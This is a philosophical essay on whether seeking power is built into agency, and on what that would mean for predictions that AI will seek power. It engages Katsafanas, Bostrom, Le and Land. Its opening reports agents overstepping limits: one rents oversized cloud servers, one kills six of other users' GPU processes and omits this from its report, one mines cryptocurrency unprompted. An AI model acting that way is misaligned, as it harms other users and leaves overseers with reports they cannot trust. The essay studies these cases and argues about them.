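# Power as a constitutive aim of agency and the prediction that AI will seek power

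## The question and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of action, the claim that power is a constitutive aim of agency means that every action aims at power, whatever else the agent wants from it, and that behaviour without this aim would not be action. The idea goes back to Friedrich Nietzsche's "will to power". Paul Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, defends a modern version, in which power means meeting and overcoming resistance in the pursuit of some end. The view was developed to explain where human beings' reasons for action come from. It bears on artificial intelligence because many researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power, usually on the ground that power is useful. If power is a constitutive aim of agency, AI systems would seek it because they are agents, whether or not it was useful to them.

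In May 2026 an AI agent set out to scan DN42, a hobby computer network. According to Riley Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, a server rented for $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent instead used five large machines from Amazon's cloud service, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory, and ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in 24 hours. The blogger Lan Tian (2026) published an account that same month, in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

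Perhaps the agent took the machines for the sake of the scan. An agent that misjudges the size of a job may rent far too much without wanting the surplus for anything else, and Cross attributes the bill to missing financial controls, because the agent had no cost ceiling and needed no human approval. *ClashBench* (2026), a study of conflicts that lead AI agents to seize resources, contains a clearer example of an agent taking a resource because its task would not run without it. The agent failed to load a model because two other users' training jobs were filling the only graphics processor (GPU). It wrote "Let me kill them to free GPU memory", ended six of their processes, finished its task with 143 GB free, and mentioned none of this in its final report.

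The cause may instead lie in the agent's training. Developers train agents by rewarding success, and if extra computing power regularly accompanies success across many training tasks, an agent may come to want it for its own sake, much as someone who began saving for a house may keep saving after buying one. The agent could then want the surplus machines even if they did nothing to help with the scan. With different training, it might not have developed this desire.

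A constitutive aim would explain the scan differently. If acting at all involves aiming at power, the agent was seeking power when it scanned the network, and it would have been seeking power whatever else it did. No change in its training could have removed that aim without also making it no longer an agent.

Power-seeking is instrumental when the agent wants power as a means to something else, and intrinsic when the agent wants power for its own sake. It would be intrinsic whether it came from a learned taste for power or from a constitutive aim. The difference is that an agent could have lacked the learned taste, but could not lack a constitutive aim and still be an agent.

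An agent's behavior will often fit more than one of these explanations. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes a study that researchers at a lab associated with the Chinese company Alibaba posted on 31 December 2025. Their agent, ROME, had started mining cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had told it to. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) discussed the episode alongside safety researchers' warnings about "convergent instrumental goals", which is the explanation from usefulness. That explanation may be right, since money buys things that many tasks require, but an agent with a trained taste for resources might also have mined cryptocurrency.

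### Agents, goals and the orthogonality thesis

For the purposes of most discussions of AI risk, an agent is a system that has goals and chooses its actions for the results it expects. Engineers use the word more loosely, for a language model that can use tools to carry out assigned tasks by itself. Philosophers of action often require more. Simon Robertson (2017) explains in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* that, on Katsafanas's account, a full action is behaviour that the agent aims to determine and control through reflective choice. The program that rented the five servers is an agent in the engineers' sense, but it may or may not meet Katsafanas's standard.

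A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Someone who wants a train ticket to visit a friend stops wanting it if the friend comes to them instead. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives survival as an example. Humans seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake. An artificial agent might not value survival for its own sake but still try to survive, because it can do more for its goals if it is around later. Similarly, an agent that seeks power might want it for its own sake or as a means to other goals.

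Bostrom's paper also contains the best-known statement of how freely an AI's goals might vary, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His examples include an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another that calculates digits of pi for ever.

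The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a very intelligent system any goal they liked. Bostrom also allows some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He writes of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers hold that certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom says that such a man may be irrational but could still plan superbly.

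If power is a constitutive aim of agency, an agent at any level of intelligence could still want to count sand, but it would also want power. Every agent on Bostrom's graph would share that aim. His "more or less" leaves room for odd exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid, but agents with no final interest in power, such as the sand-counter and the calculator of pi, are ordinary cases in his scheme. The limit would come from agency rather than growing intelligence, so it would apply equally to dull and brilliant agents.

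A constitutive aim of agency would also apply only to agents. Bostrom mentions the possibility of a highly intelligent "optimization process" in which nothing works like a human belief or desire. If such a system were not an agent, it need not have that aim, and orthogonality could hold for it in full.

*Artificial Will*, Vincent Le's doctoral thesis (2024), set Nietzsche against Bostrom and suggested that an AI's own, more fundamental drives might override the ends people expect it to pursue. The philosopher Nick Land had earlier attacked the orthogonality thesis in a similar spirit. Most work on AI power-seeking does not rely on the idea that power is a constitutive aim of agency and argues, as Bostrom does, that an AI would seek power because it is useful for achieving other goals.

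### What makes an aim constitutive

Katsafanas gives an exact definition. It relies on the distinction between a type and its tokens: chess-playing is a type of activity, and each particular episode of it is a token of that type. Let A be a type of attitude or event, and let G be a goal. Then A constitutively aims at G if and only if

1. each token of A aims at G, and
2. aiming at G is part of what makes something a token of A.

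The first condition could hold by accident. Suppose that everyone who ever played chess had also hoped to impress somebody. Every instance of chess-playing would then have had that aim, yet a game played alone, with nobody to impress, would still have been chess. The second condition rules out such coincidences, and a prediction about AI depends heavily on it. Even if a survey of human conduct showed that people always aim at power in what they do, it would not follow that a machine with a quite different origin does so too. But if the aim is part of what makes behaviour action, every agent has it, including those that nobody has built yet.

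Chess is also Katsafanas's own example, with checkmate as the aim. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't try to achieve checkmate is not really playing chess. (Strictly, the aim is checkmate or a draw, as he notes in *Constitutivism*, a shorter survey of the subject.) A player can want other things too, and may see a mate in two moves but pass it up to prolong the game, try a risky plan, or teach the opponent something. But a person who departs too far from the aim is no longer playing chess.

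Katsafanas agrees that people would ordinarily say someone who plays chess to lose is playing chess. But he replies that this description leaves out something important, since the player is engaged in a variant, or a more complicated activity, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the usual one. This matters for the case of power because it means that a constitutive aim can be present and still be overruled by other aims. The definition requires the aim to be present but does not fix how strong it is.

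Constitutivists stress that a chess player can stop aiming at checkmate by quitting the game, but an agent can stop acting only by ceasing to do anything intentionally, for instance by falling asleep. If action has a constitutive aim, an agent has that aim for as long as it acts.

Chess is an easy case because people designed it with rules and a way to win. Katsafanas concedes that actions are much more varied. Walking to a shop, writing a paper, robbing a store and deciding to take a nap have no obvious goal in common, and philosophers who think there is one disagree about what it is. David Velleman proposes self-understanding, meaning that in everything people do, they also aim to know what they are doing. Katsafanas proposes two aims. One is power, and the other is a kind of approval of one's own action that would survive learning more about the motives behind it.

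In reviewing Katsafanas's book *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Alex Silk points out that power in this theory means seeking out and overcoming resistance to one's ends, rather than brute domination. A climber or a chess player can do this without ruling anybody. Servers and money are power in a more familiar sense, and the two kinds need not go together. Renting five oversized machines makes a network scan easier, so an agent seeking resistance might not want them.

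### The descriptive claim and the normative claim

Philosophers are mostly interested in constitutive aims for their use in ethics. Constitutivism is the view that norms or reasons for action follow from the constitutive aims of action or agency. The argument starts from the claim that every action aims at some goal G and would not be an action otherwise, which Katsafanas calls "a merely descriptive premise". To derive reasons from this premise, he adds what he calls Success, the principle that an aim sets a standard of success for whoever has it and gives them reasons to meet that standard. For example, a chess player has a reason to move the rook if doing so would bring checkmate closer. Likewise, if all action aims at power, every agent has some reason to do what serves power, whatever its other preferences.

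Only the descriptive claim can support a forecast of behaviour, because agents often fail to do what they have reason to do. A weak chess player has good reason to protect the queen but may lose it anyway. To predict the game, we need to know what the player wants and how well they understand the position. Even if AI systems ought to pursue power by some standard internal to action, it would not follow that they will.

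The prediction that AI will seek power can also hold if constitutivism fails as a theory of reasons. Some philosophers deny that aims create reasons, because otherwise a person who aims at murder would thereby have a reason to commit it. Robertson also doubts that constitutive aims can generate norms. Someone could accept these doubts and still believe that every agent in fact pursues power.

A constitutive aim can support predictions about behavior only if "aim" means a goal that the agent really has. Philosophers sometimes use the word in a thinner sense, as when they say that belief aims at truth and mean only that a false belief is incorrect. An aim in that sense might be universal and still give no basis for predicting what agents do. Keshav Singh notes in *What's in an Aim?* that Velleman and Katsafanas use the stronger sense, in which a constitutive aim is a goal or end. Their claims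 are therefore of the right kind to support predictions, provided that their accounts of action are correct. Katsafanas says that a constitutivist theory can be only as plausible as the account of action it starts from.

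## Katsafanas's argument that all action aims at overcoming resistance

People desire particular things, such as a meal or a new job, but Katsafanas thinks they also have drives, which are lasting dispositions toward kinds of activity. He concludes from how drives work that people aim to meet and overcome resistance in every action, whatever else they want from it. He put forward this version of constitutivism in the article *Deriving ethics from action* (2011) and in the book *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). His critics mostly discuss the book, and he answered some of them in *Response to Bernard Reginster, Jorah Dannenberg, and Andrew Huddleston* (2016).

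The theory takes its sense of power from Reginster. Huddleston (2016) points out in *Normativity and the Will to Power* that Reginster's *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) offered an alternative to reading Nietzsche's will to power as a will to dominate. On Reginster's reading, to will power is to want to encounter obstacles and overcome them. Nietzsche described happiness in similar terms, as the "feeling that power grows, that a resistance is overcome", in a passage that Siemens (2018) uses as an epigraph in *Nietzsche on Productive Resistance*. For example, someone who loves jigsaws doesn't get this feeling from a puzzle that is already assembled.

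Katsafanas's definition, which Ariela Tubert (2014) quotes in a review of the book, adds that people seek this resistance "in the pursuit of some end". The resistance is always to achieving some other end, so nobody could will only power.

Scholars disagree about how much of this is in Nietzsche. Tom Stern argues in *Against Nietzsche's Theory of the Drives* that Nietzsche had no coherent account of drives at all. That would matter to a historian, but Katsafanas mainly wants to know whether the theory is true of people. His argument, with the reasoning about activity spelled out, runs as follows:

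1. Drives aim at activity, and particular goals serve only as occasions for it.
2. Activity of this kind requires resistance.
3. So actions that come from drives aim at encountering and overcoming resistance.
4. All human actions come from drives.
5. So all human actions aim at encountering and overcoming resistance.

### What a drive is

Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, describes a drive as a disposition that shapes how things look and feel to the person who has it. Food looks better to a hungry person, and a person with a strong aggressive drive may take a waiter's slowness for an insult. Katsafanas does not count habits such as scratching one's head while thinking or forgetting one's keys every morning as drives, because they do not make anything seem attractive or worth doing. He also rejects the idea that drives are little agents inside the person, because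 explaining agency by adding more agents explains nothing. When he writes that a drive "aims" at something, he is describing what the person finds appealing and tends to do.

Katsafanas distinguishes the aim of a drive from its objects. The aim of the aggressive drive is aggressive activity, and its objects are whoever the person happens to quarrel with. The objects of a creative drive can also change, and someone may paint for a year and then turn to composing music. Finishing a painting satisfies the drive only temporarily, and the painter soon wants to start another. Katsafanas thinks an ordinary desire, by contrast, ends when the person gets the thing they wanted. Someone who wants to post a letter stops wanting to once it is in the box.

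### From activity to resistance

Suppose somebody wants the activity itself, and the goal only gives them an occasion for it. A goal they could reach at once would be of little use, because the activity would be over as soon as it began, so they need one that takes some effort. Katsafanas infers that people who act from a drive aim to encounter and overcome resistance. On his account, will to power is, in a phrase that Robertson quotes, "a description of the form that all drive-motivated actions take", rather than another drive alongside hunger and aggression.

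Katsafanas qualifies this conclusion, which sounds false on its own. People need not be aware of the aim. They also do not want every kind of resistance, or they would chop off their own limbs to make everyday tasks more challenging. They want resistance that fits the activity, usually at a level they find hard but manageable. Power also comes in degrees, depending on how great the resistance is and how hard the person tries to overcome it, so one action can achieve the aim much more fully than another.

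Huddleston objects that an action can require something without aiming at it. Every action uses energy, but people do not generally act in order to use energy. A pilot may have to fly through clouds to reach a destination without aiming to fly through them. Resistance might likewise be something that people always meet but would often be glad to avoid.

The inference from activity to resistance is most convincing where difficulty is part of the appeal. Someone who refuses to look up the answers to a crossword, for example, values the difficulty. But people can want an activity to continue without wanting it to be difficult. Someone floating on their back in a warm sea may want to continue for an hour without wanting waves to make it harder.

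Katsafanas deals with such cases by looking for small resistances. His own example is a person who loafs on a couch watching a lowbrow sitcom. He says that even this person has to follow the programme, hold themselves up on the couch and resist desires to do something else. Loafing is at least slightly more demanding than sleeping. The floating swimmer presumably qualifies too, since staying afloat takes a little effort.

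Silk changes the example to remove most of these resistances. The viewer could be lying down, with their head at the perfect angle to the screen, and be happy to let their eyes close or their thoughts wander. Silk doubts that the viewer would aim to overcome any resistance that remained. Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, says that any resistance in watching television seems to be "at best an annoying distraction" from the story. He adds that forces also oppose one another where nobody is acting, as when a shelf holds a book above the floor. Finding resistance in an event therefore does not show that anyone was seeking it.

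These objections seem right to me about the couch, and Huddleston makes the same point with more ordinary examples from daily life. He is very near-sighted, so he leaves his glasses in the same place every night, and in the morning he does not hope that he will have to search for them or that the coffee machine will be broken. Later he may go to the gym and deliberately set the rowing machine to a higher resistance, or play squash against somebody he cannot easily beat.

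Most people would recognise the difference between the squash and the coffee, and Katsafanas's theory has to treat it as a difference of degree.

Huddleston prefers a more modest claim, that for some goals people want both the goal and some resistance to reaching it. This would explain the squash player without implying that the coffee drinker wants resistance. He also thinks that people who want power may want a different kind, either capacities, meaning the features that enable them to reach their goals, or dominance, meaning a position where they have succeeded and know it. Someone can want either of these and regard the obstacles along the way as a nuisance. A footnote describes an omnipotent being who instantly gets whatever it wishes for. If power were only the overcoming of resistance, this being would be powerless, because it never has to overcome anything.

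### Whether drives lie behind every action

The argument also requires that drives motivate every human action. A constitutive aim has to be present in every action, so a single action that came from an ordinary desire rather than a drive would refute the conclusion, unless that action aimed at resistance for some other reason.

Leffler thinks that there are many such actions. He wonders whether there is a drive that has academic writing as its object, or whether he wrote his paper because he wanted to. He also suggests that his desire to watch the football club Tottenham Hotspur might come from his circumstances and a general disposition to form desires. Philosophers on all sides, including Katsafanas, accept that desires at least sometimes move people to act. If desires can explain these cases, Leffler sees no reason to posit a drive for each of them as well.

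Katsafanas replies that a small action is often part of a larger one. Moving a pen across a page is hardly challenging, but the person doing it may be writing a philosophy paper, which is. He counts an action as part of a larger one when the two have a common causal history. He also holds that drives generate desires, so he can trace the pen's movement to a desire to write a sentence, and that desire to a drive that the whole project expresses.

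Leffler agrees that people do many small things for the sake of larger ones, but points out that the larger project could come from a desire. To rule this out, Katsafanas would have to show that every desire comes from a drive, and Leffler finds no argument for that in the book.

Silk finds a different fault with the reply, which assumes that if a large action aims at resistance, so does each of its parts. Living one's life might count as a very large action, and it is plausible that everyone must aim to overcome some resistance in the course of a life. It would follow that every action of every person aims at power, even taking a nap. Silk thinks this conclusion comes too easily and may make the claim trivial. By the same reasoning, any aim of a person's life as a whole would also be an aim of each of their actions.

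As positive evidence, Katsafanas cites psychological research suggesting that people are most satisfied by activities that challenge them without exceeding their abilities. He also follows Nietzsche in thinking that no achievement satisfies people permanently, and that creative people care more about creating than about the finished works. He argues that if satisfaction comes from the process, then people aim at the process.

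Luca Ferrero (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Ethics*, accepts that people have some drives but finds this evidence too weak to show that drives motivate all of their actions. People might find challenges most satisfying and still do many things for other reasons. Ferrero also suggests that the restlessness Nietzsche observed may come partly from the world, because much of what people attain is unstable. A gardener who has to weed every week may not want to keep weeding forever. Leffler adds that the research is compatible with people simply having desires that are hard to satisfy.

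The evidence fits Huddleston's modest claim at least as well as it fits Katsafanas's universal one. To support the universal claim, it would have to cover dull actions as well as absorbing ones, but the studies of satisfaction are about absorbing ones.

### A painkiller and the short way home

Someone who takes a tablet for a headache wants the pain to stop, and once it stops they have no further interest in tablets. This looks like an ordinary desire, which ends when the person gets what they want.

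Katsafanas could point to small resistances, such as the child-proof cap on the bottle, but the person would be pleased to find the cap already off. He could say instead that taking the tablet is part of a larger action, because the person wants to get back to a difficult piece of work. That may be true of some people with headaches, but others only want to go to sleep, and a dying patient who asks for morphine may have no further projects.

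A more interesting reply would be that the pain is itself the resistance, which the person overcomes by taking the tablet. But will to power is an aim of encountering resistance as well as overcoming it. A climber is glad that the mountain is there, whereas the person with the headache would have taken something at breakfast to prevent it if they could.

Suppose someone can walk home in ten minutes along a flat road or in twenty-five over a steep hill, and takes the flat road. Both options are the same activity, and the walker chooses the one with less resistance. Leffler has this kind of case in mind when he says that people sometimes act to minimise resistance.

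Katsafanas can account for this in several ways. The walker may be tired, or may be saving energy for something more demanding in the evening. Katsafanas does not claim that people always choose the action with the most resistance, and other aims can outweigh a constitutive one, as they can in chess. The flat road also offers a little resistance.

But if the walker has even a weak aim of meeting resistance, it should lead them to choose the hill when no other aim opposes it. Imagine that they are rested, have nothing to do at home and do not care about the view. Some people would then climb the hill for the exercise or the challenge. If others still took the flat road, a defender of the theory could suppose that an unnoticed aim had outweighed their aim at power. But the walk itself would then provide no evidence of an aim at power, and the evidence would have to come from the general theory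 of drives.

People who love difficulty are often selective about it. A hill walker may drive to the hill and park as close as possible. Huddleston's modest claim predicts this, because the walker wants resistance from the hill but not from the journey there. Katsafanas can say that the drive is part of the day's larger action, but then he has to explain why someone who aims at resistance throughout would take care to remove it from one part.

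### Stable approval and the priority of power

Katsafanas thinks action has a second constitutive aim, which he calls agential activity. When people deliberate, they take the result to settle what they will do, and they aim to do something they approve of. But their motives can influence the deliberation without their noticing. Someone may write a harsh review believing they are only being honest, and later realise they envied the author. If they no longer approve of the review once they know this, they were less in control of writing it than they thought. Katsafanas therefore says people aim at stable approval, which further knowledge of their motives would not undermine.

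Leffler doubts that stable approval is enough for control. He imagines a mugger who shoots at a man and misses, but the bullet ricochets and hits the man anyway. The mugger may still approve of the shot no matter how much he learns about it, even though he hit the man by luck.

Katsafanas uses the idea of stable approval to argue that power has a special standing among a person's values. If will to power helps to produce every action, people who fully understand their motives will find it among the causes of everything they do. Their approval of an action is therefore stable only if they can approve of it while knowing that will to power helped to cause it. Katsafanas concludes that only two responses are fully coherent, "total rejection or total acceptance", meaning that a person can either deplore action as such or approve of the aim that all action shares.

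From this he concludes that people must give up any value that conflicts with the aim at power. They can normally resolve a conflict between values by giving up either one or finding a compromise, but they cannot give up the aim at power for as long as they act. Ferrero lists certain forms of asceticism and the disvaluing of suffering among the values that Katsafanas would have people change or reject. The remaining values still give people independent reasons, which can outweigh the reasons that come from power on a particular occasion. For example, a philosopher who is tired after hours of work on a hard problem may have most reason to watch television.

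Several critics deny that people have to approve of will to power just because it moves them. Silk observes that someone can approve of an action without approving of everything that caused it. A person might be glad they did something and still reject the resentment that led them to do it. Tubert compares the agent to Sisyphus, who can't escape the aim of pushing his rock up the hill but need not love doing so. According to Ferrero, the argument assumes that people must succeed in approving of their actions, when it shows at most that they aim to. Someone could condemn the endless striving of human life, as Arthur Schopenhauer did, and accept that they will never fully approve of what they do.

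The rule about conflicts is also hard to reconcile with the claim that other values can outweigh power. Suppose, to use Silk's example, that will to power gives a person some reason to put their hand in a fire, and that the value they place on self-preservation gives them a much stronger reason not to. By Katsafanas's definition the two conflict, because one recommends what the other counts against. The person should then give up valuing self-preservation, so it could not outweigh anything. Silk suggests that Katsafanas could avoid the contradiction by saying that a value conflicts with power only if the two clash in a sufficient range of circumstances.

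Robertson's main objection is that the theory cannot explain why anyone has more reason to seek a lot of power than a little. Since even loafing on a couch realises the aim to some extent, a person could satisfy it without getting up. Katsafanas answers that the reasons from power outweigh the others over time because there are so many of them. He compares a life of loafing with a life of philosophical work, each made up of a long series of actions. The aim of power gives the person a reason against every act of loafing and for every act of philosophy, while their other motives favour loafing only some of the time. If all the reasons have equal weight, the person has more reason overall to choose philosophy.

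Robertson disputes how Katsafanas counts reasons. Loafing involves some resistance, so the aim of power should provide a reason for it too. Philosophy's greater resistance is a reason to do philosophy, but not a separate reason against loafing, just as a reason to help Ann is not a further reason against helping Bob. Even if Katsafanas could count these extra reasons, a committed loafer would have just as many against philosophy, because it gets in the way of loafing. Robertson also questions the assumption that all reasons weigh the same. If Ann is in desperate need and Bob is in minor trouble, the reason to help Ann seems much stronger.

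He illustrates the consequences with Fred, a serial killer who wholeheartedly approves of what he does. Killing people for years without being caught involves a great deal of resistance, so both power and his own values appear to give Fred reasons to continue. Katsafanas says that most people hold other values that rule out murder, and that art and intellectual work offer just as much resistance. As Ferrero notes, this does not help with people who lack those values, and Katsafanas gives no argument that the harmless activities offer as much resistance.

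Most of this dispute concerns what people have reason to do. If Robertson is right, Fred and the loafer may have no special reason to seek greater power, but they may still aim at resistance in everything they do. The objections from Huddleston, Leffler and Ferrero damage the descriptive claim more, because they give reasons to think that people often have no such aim.

### What the argument would establish about human beings

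If the argument succeeded, it would show that every human action aims at some resistance. It would also explain why people so rarely settle down once they have what they wanted, since the drives behind their actions would keep leading them to new objects. It would not show that people want to rule others or accumulate money, or that they take the hardest course available. The resistance they seek could be slight, such as that involved in watching a sitcom.

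The conclusion would rest partly on the empirical claim that people have drives and the much stronger one that drives lie behind everything they do. But Katsafanas presents the link between drives and resistance as a consequence of what drives are, so he would expect it to hold for any creature that had them. He derives the aim of stable approval from the nature of reflective action, not from human psychology in particular.

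In a passage that Ferrero quotes, Katsafanas accepts that "we might have evolved differently and not be motivated by drives", and that different normative claims would then apply to us. Ferrero takes this to mean that will to power is a contingent feature of human agents, inescapable for them but not for every being that can reflect and act on its intentions.

This makes it hard to see how power could be a constitutive aim of action in the strict sense, in which the aim is part of what makes something an action. Even if all human actions come from drives, and actions that come from drives must aim at resistance, it does not follow that something must aim at resistance to count as an action.

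Huddleston argues that a feature could be present in every action without being what makes something an action. Every species that has kidneys also has a heart, but having a heart is not what makes it a species with kidneys. He thinks a simpler account may be enough, on which an action is behaviour aimed at a goal that guides the agent and that the agent in some way represents. People in another possible world could meet that description without aiming to overcome anything, and Huddleston finds it very implausible to deny that they would be acting.

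Katsafanas could reply that his subject is human action, and that for human beings the aim is inescapable. But he also says that different normative claims would apply to us if we had evolved without drives. Since normative claims in his sense apply only to agents, he seems to allow that we would still be agents in that case. His argument gives no reason to think that agents without drives would aim at power.

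## The argument that needing power as a means makes it the real end

Vincent Le, whose thesis set Nietzsche against Bostrom, argues without relying on human psychology that every intelligent system has a drive toward power. He starts from the fact that nothing can pursue a goal without means. He takes "power" as Nietzsche's name for the means that every goal requires, such as better thinking, creativity and resources. He infers that intelligent systems have a basic drive toward these things, whatever goals their makers choose for them. An advanced AI might then drop those goals and keep the drive.

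This argument would apply to machines more easily than Katsafanas's does, because a machine would need only a goal, not drives like a person's. But Katsafanas uses "power" to mean overcoming resistance, while Le uses it to mean capacities and resources, which tend to make resistance smaller. Le does quote Nietzsche on the desire to "apply and exercise" power, which sounds closer to Katsafanas's meaning, since someone who wants to exercise their strength may welcome a strong opponent. But he doesn't use this idea in his argument about means.

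### From means to drives

With its steps separated, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that pursues any goal has to use power, in the form of intelligence, creativity and resources.
2. So power is a condition of willing anything at all.
3. An intelligent system has a basic drive toward whatever is a condition of its willing anything.
4. So every intelligent system has a basic drive toward power.
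5. A sufficiently advanced system would recognise that its other goals were only ways of pursuing power, and would then pursue power for its own sake.

Le calls this reasoning transcendental. The term comes from Immanuel Kant and describes arguing from something everyone accepts to what must be true for it to be possible.

Le's confidence in the last step varies. In the abstract of a talk at Deakin University in March 2025, Le wrote only that an AI "might" reject the goals people give it. But in *What AI Wants*, Le expects any sufficiently advanced intelligence to see that the sole end worthy of it is "power for power's sake". The cautious wording makes sense if every system has the drive but other goals can outweigh it.

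The first step is stronger than anything Bostrom claims. He thinks intelligence and resources are useful for a very wide range of goals, but Le needs them to be necessary for all goals. Every goal requires some means, but different goals require different ones. A violinist needs a violin, and a machine that counts grains of sand needs a way to detect them. If "power" covers all of these, it means whatever a goal happens to need, and a drive toward it has no definite object. If it means something definite, such as more computers, some goals do not require it. For example, a program that alphabetizes ten names needs no more computing power than it already has.

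Even if there were a means that every goal required, the third step would not follow. People need oxygen to pursue any goal, yet few want it as an end, and most rarely think about it. A diver does make an effort to get it, but only as a means. If people could live without oxygen, hardly anyone would feel that they had lost what they had really wanted all along.

Le could reply that agents usually get oxygen without effort but have to work for power. Power would then be like the diver's tank. This would explain why agents seek power, but it wouldn't show that they want it for its own sake.

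A passage that Le quotes from Nietzsche suggests a closer connection, because it says that to will at all is "in effect to intend to become stronger". This has some plausibility, since a person who intends to learn the violin but doesn't intend to get hold of one does not seem to intend it seriously. Perhaps intending an end includes intending the means, in which case every agent would aim to acquire means simply by being an agent. But the learner intends to get one violin, in order to play it, and will lose interest in it if they lose interest in playing. The aim of acquiring means might therefore be constitutive of agency and still be instrumental. It is also limited, because the agent needs only enough means for the goal it has.

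*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats instrumental goals as structural features of AI systems, which people should manage rather than try to eliminate. Someone could agree that pursuing means is a basic feature of anything with goals without accepting that the means are the real ends.

Some environmental ethicists make a similar move from means to ends. Elliot (2005), in *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value*, describes their view that nature has more than instrumental value because it produces so much that is valuable in itself. Critics find it bizarre that a thing's usefulness could give it this further value. But even if the critics are wrong, the inference would not help Le much. It concerns what is valuable, and an agent may not want what is valuable. Also, nature would get this further value from the valuable things it produces. If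 power likewise got its value from the goals it served, that value would hardly give an AI a reason to abandon those goals.

### Whether an AI would see through its goals

Le takes from Nietzsche a distinction between two types of intelligent being. The lower type, which includes human beings, treats power as a means of survival, while a higher type would pursue it as an end in itself. This is a problem for the argument, because if human beings treat power as a means, then having goals is not enough to make a creature want power for its own sake.

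Le answers that people misunderstand what they want. He compares this to a romantic comedy in which the hero chases the most popular person in school, then realizes they loved their best friend all along. But the hero has evidence of that love, such as being miserable whenever the friend is away. The corresponding evidence about an AI would be that it sought power even where power did nothing for its other goals. That all goals require means is not evidence that an AI wants power for its own sake, since an AI that wanted power only as a means would need it just as much.

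Suppose that an AI built to count sand reads Le and comes to believe that counting was only ever an occasion for gaining power. Bostrom mentions David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. If Hume was right, the new belief would change what the AI does only if it bears on something the AI already wanted. Otherwise, the AI might carry on counting. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly predicts that an artificial general intelligence will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless".

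Le suspects that Bostrom and the philosopher Reza Negarestani, whom he also criticizes, reject built-in drives to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". But whether AI systems have a drive toward power is a factual question, and someone who keeps facts and values strictly apart can still ask for evidence that they do.

One part of Le's view does lead to a distinctive prediction, that an advanced AI would give itself up if something more inventive could take its place. He divides the goals on Bostrom's list into those that preserve an agent and those that create something new, and he thinks the creative ones are more basic. He draws on Lou Salomé and Sabina Spielrein, early psychoanalysts who were struck by how single cells fuse and are lost in forming a new organism. Bostrom's sand-counter might also build a successor and switch itself off, but it would first want to make sure that the successor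 would count sand, while Le's AI would not care whether its successor shared its goals. The comparison with cells offers little support for Le's prediction, because cells have no goals to give up.

### Land and the will to think

Nick Land, the philosopher who attacked the orthogonality thesis before Le did, starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's list of things that an AI would find useful for almost any goal, including self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity. Orthogonalists regard these "Omohundro drives" as instrumental. In a blog post, "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land replied that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", so there is no other purpose for them to serve.

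Unlike Le, Land appeals to history. He writes, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. For example, people love their friends for their own sake, but perhaps only because friendship helped their ancestors survive and have children.

Pollack finds the historical claim plausible but regards the claim that no purposes could come from outside nature as a statement of faith. Even if none do, Land's argument faces a difficulty. If friendship began as a means, it has since become an end, along with music, play, revenge and many other things that are not on Omohundro's list. Evolution seems to have increased the number of final goals. People who want friends will sometimes give up money, safety and the chance of children for them, and learning where the desire came from does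 not usually remove it. So Land's history shows how a means can become an end that people pursue independently of its original purpose, as the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect.

Land's will-to-think argument is another reply to a well-known thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he opposes killing and can foresee what he would do after taking it. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he could not understand without first taking it. Gandhi must decide whether he trusts anything more than intelligence to guide him. Land thinks that refusing undermines itself, because anyone who tries to justify it has to think, and so relies on what they are refusing to put first.

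But relying on thought is different from wanting as much of it as possible. A traveller who consults a map and decides on that basis to stay at home has relied on the map without coming to want more maps. Gandhi also has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out which changes to his values he would consider improvements.

Land also assumes that a more intelligent Gandhi would be a better guide to what is right. The pill would make him better at getting whatever he wanted after taking it, but the dispute is about whether he would want better things. An orthogonalist will say that the pill might produce a brilliant murderer.

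The argument does work better for someone whose values are unfinished. A person who wants to live well but is not sure what that involves may reasonably risk a change of values, as people do when they go to university or join a monastery. Similarly, an AI told to protect "nature" would have to decide whether this included parks or viruses, and its goal would depend partly on how it thought about such cases. Thinking therefore plays a large part in settling what an agent wants, but that doesn't make it the only thing the agent wants.

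Land ends by asking who will win, those who limit thought for the sake of their values or those who do not. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, December 2025), Negarestani responds by accusing Land of treating survival as a justification, so that whatever wins must have been right. A virus that wiped out humanity would have won without refuting anybody. This is a good reply to Land's enthusiasm for superintelligence, but it doesn't undermine his forecast, because systems that care only about their own growth could win whether or not they deserved to.

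### A better argument for Le and Land

Le and Land could give up the claim that needing something amounts to wanting it, and argue instead about which motives last. An AI might rewrite itself thousands of times, each time risking a change in what it wants. Nearly every version would have a reason to keep the ability to plan and the habit of gathering resources, because they help with almost any goal, but only a version that still wanted to count sand would have a reason to preserve that desire. After enough rewrites, the AI might lose its interest in sand but keep its habit of gathering resources. Competition between AI systems could have a similar effect.

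This is a claim about how AI systems change over time, so evidence could count for or against it, and the oxygen example does not refute it.

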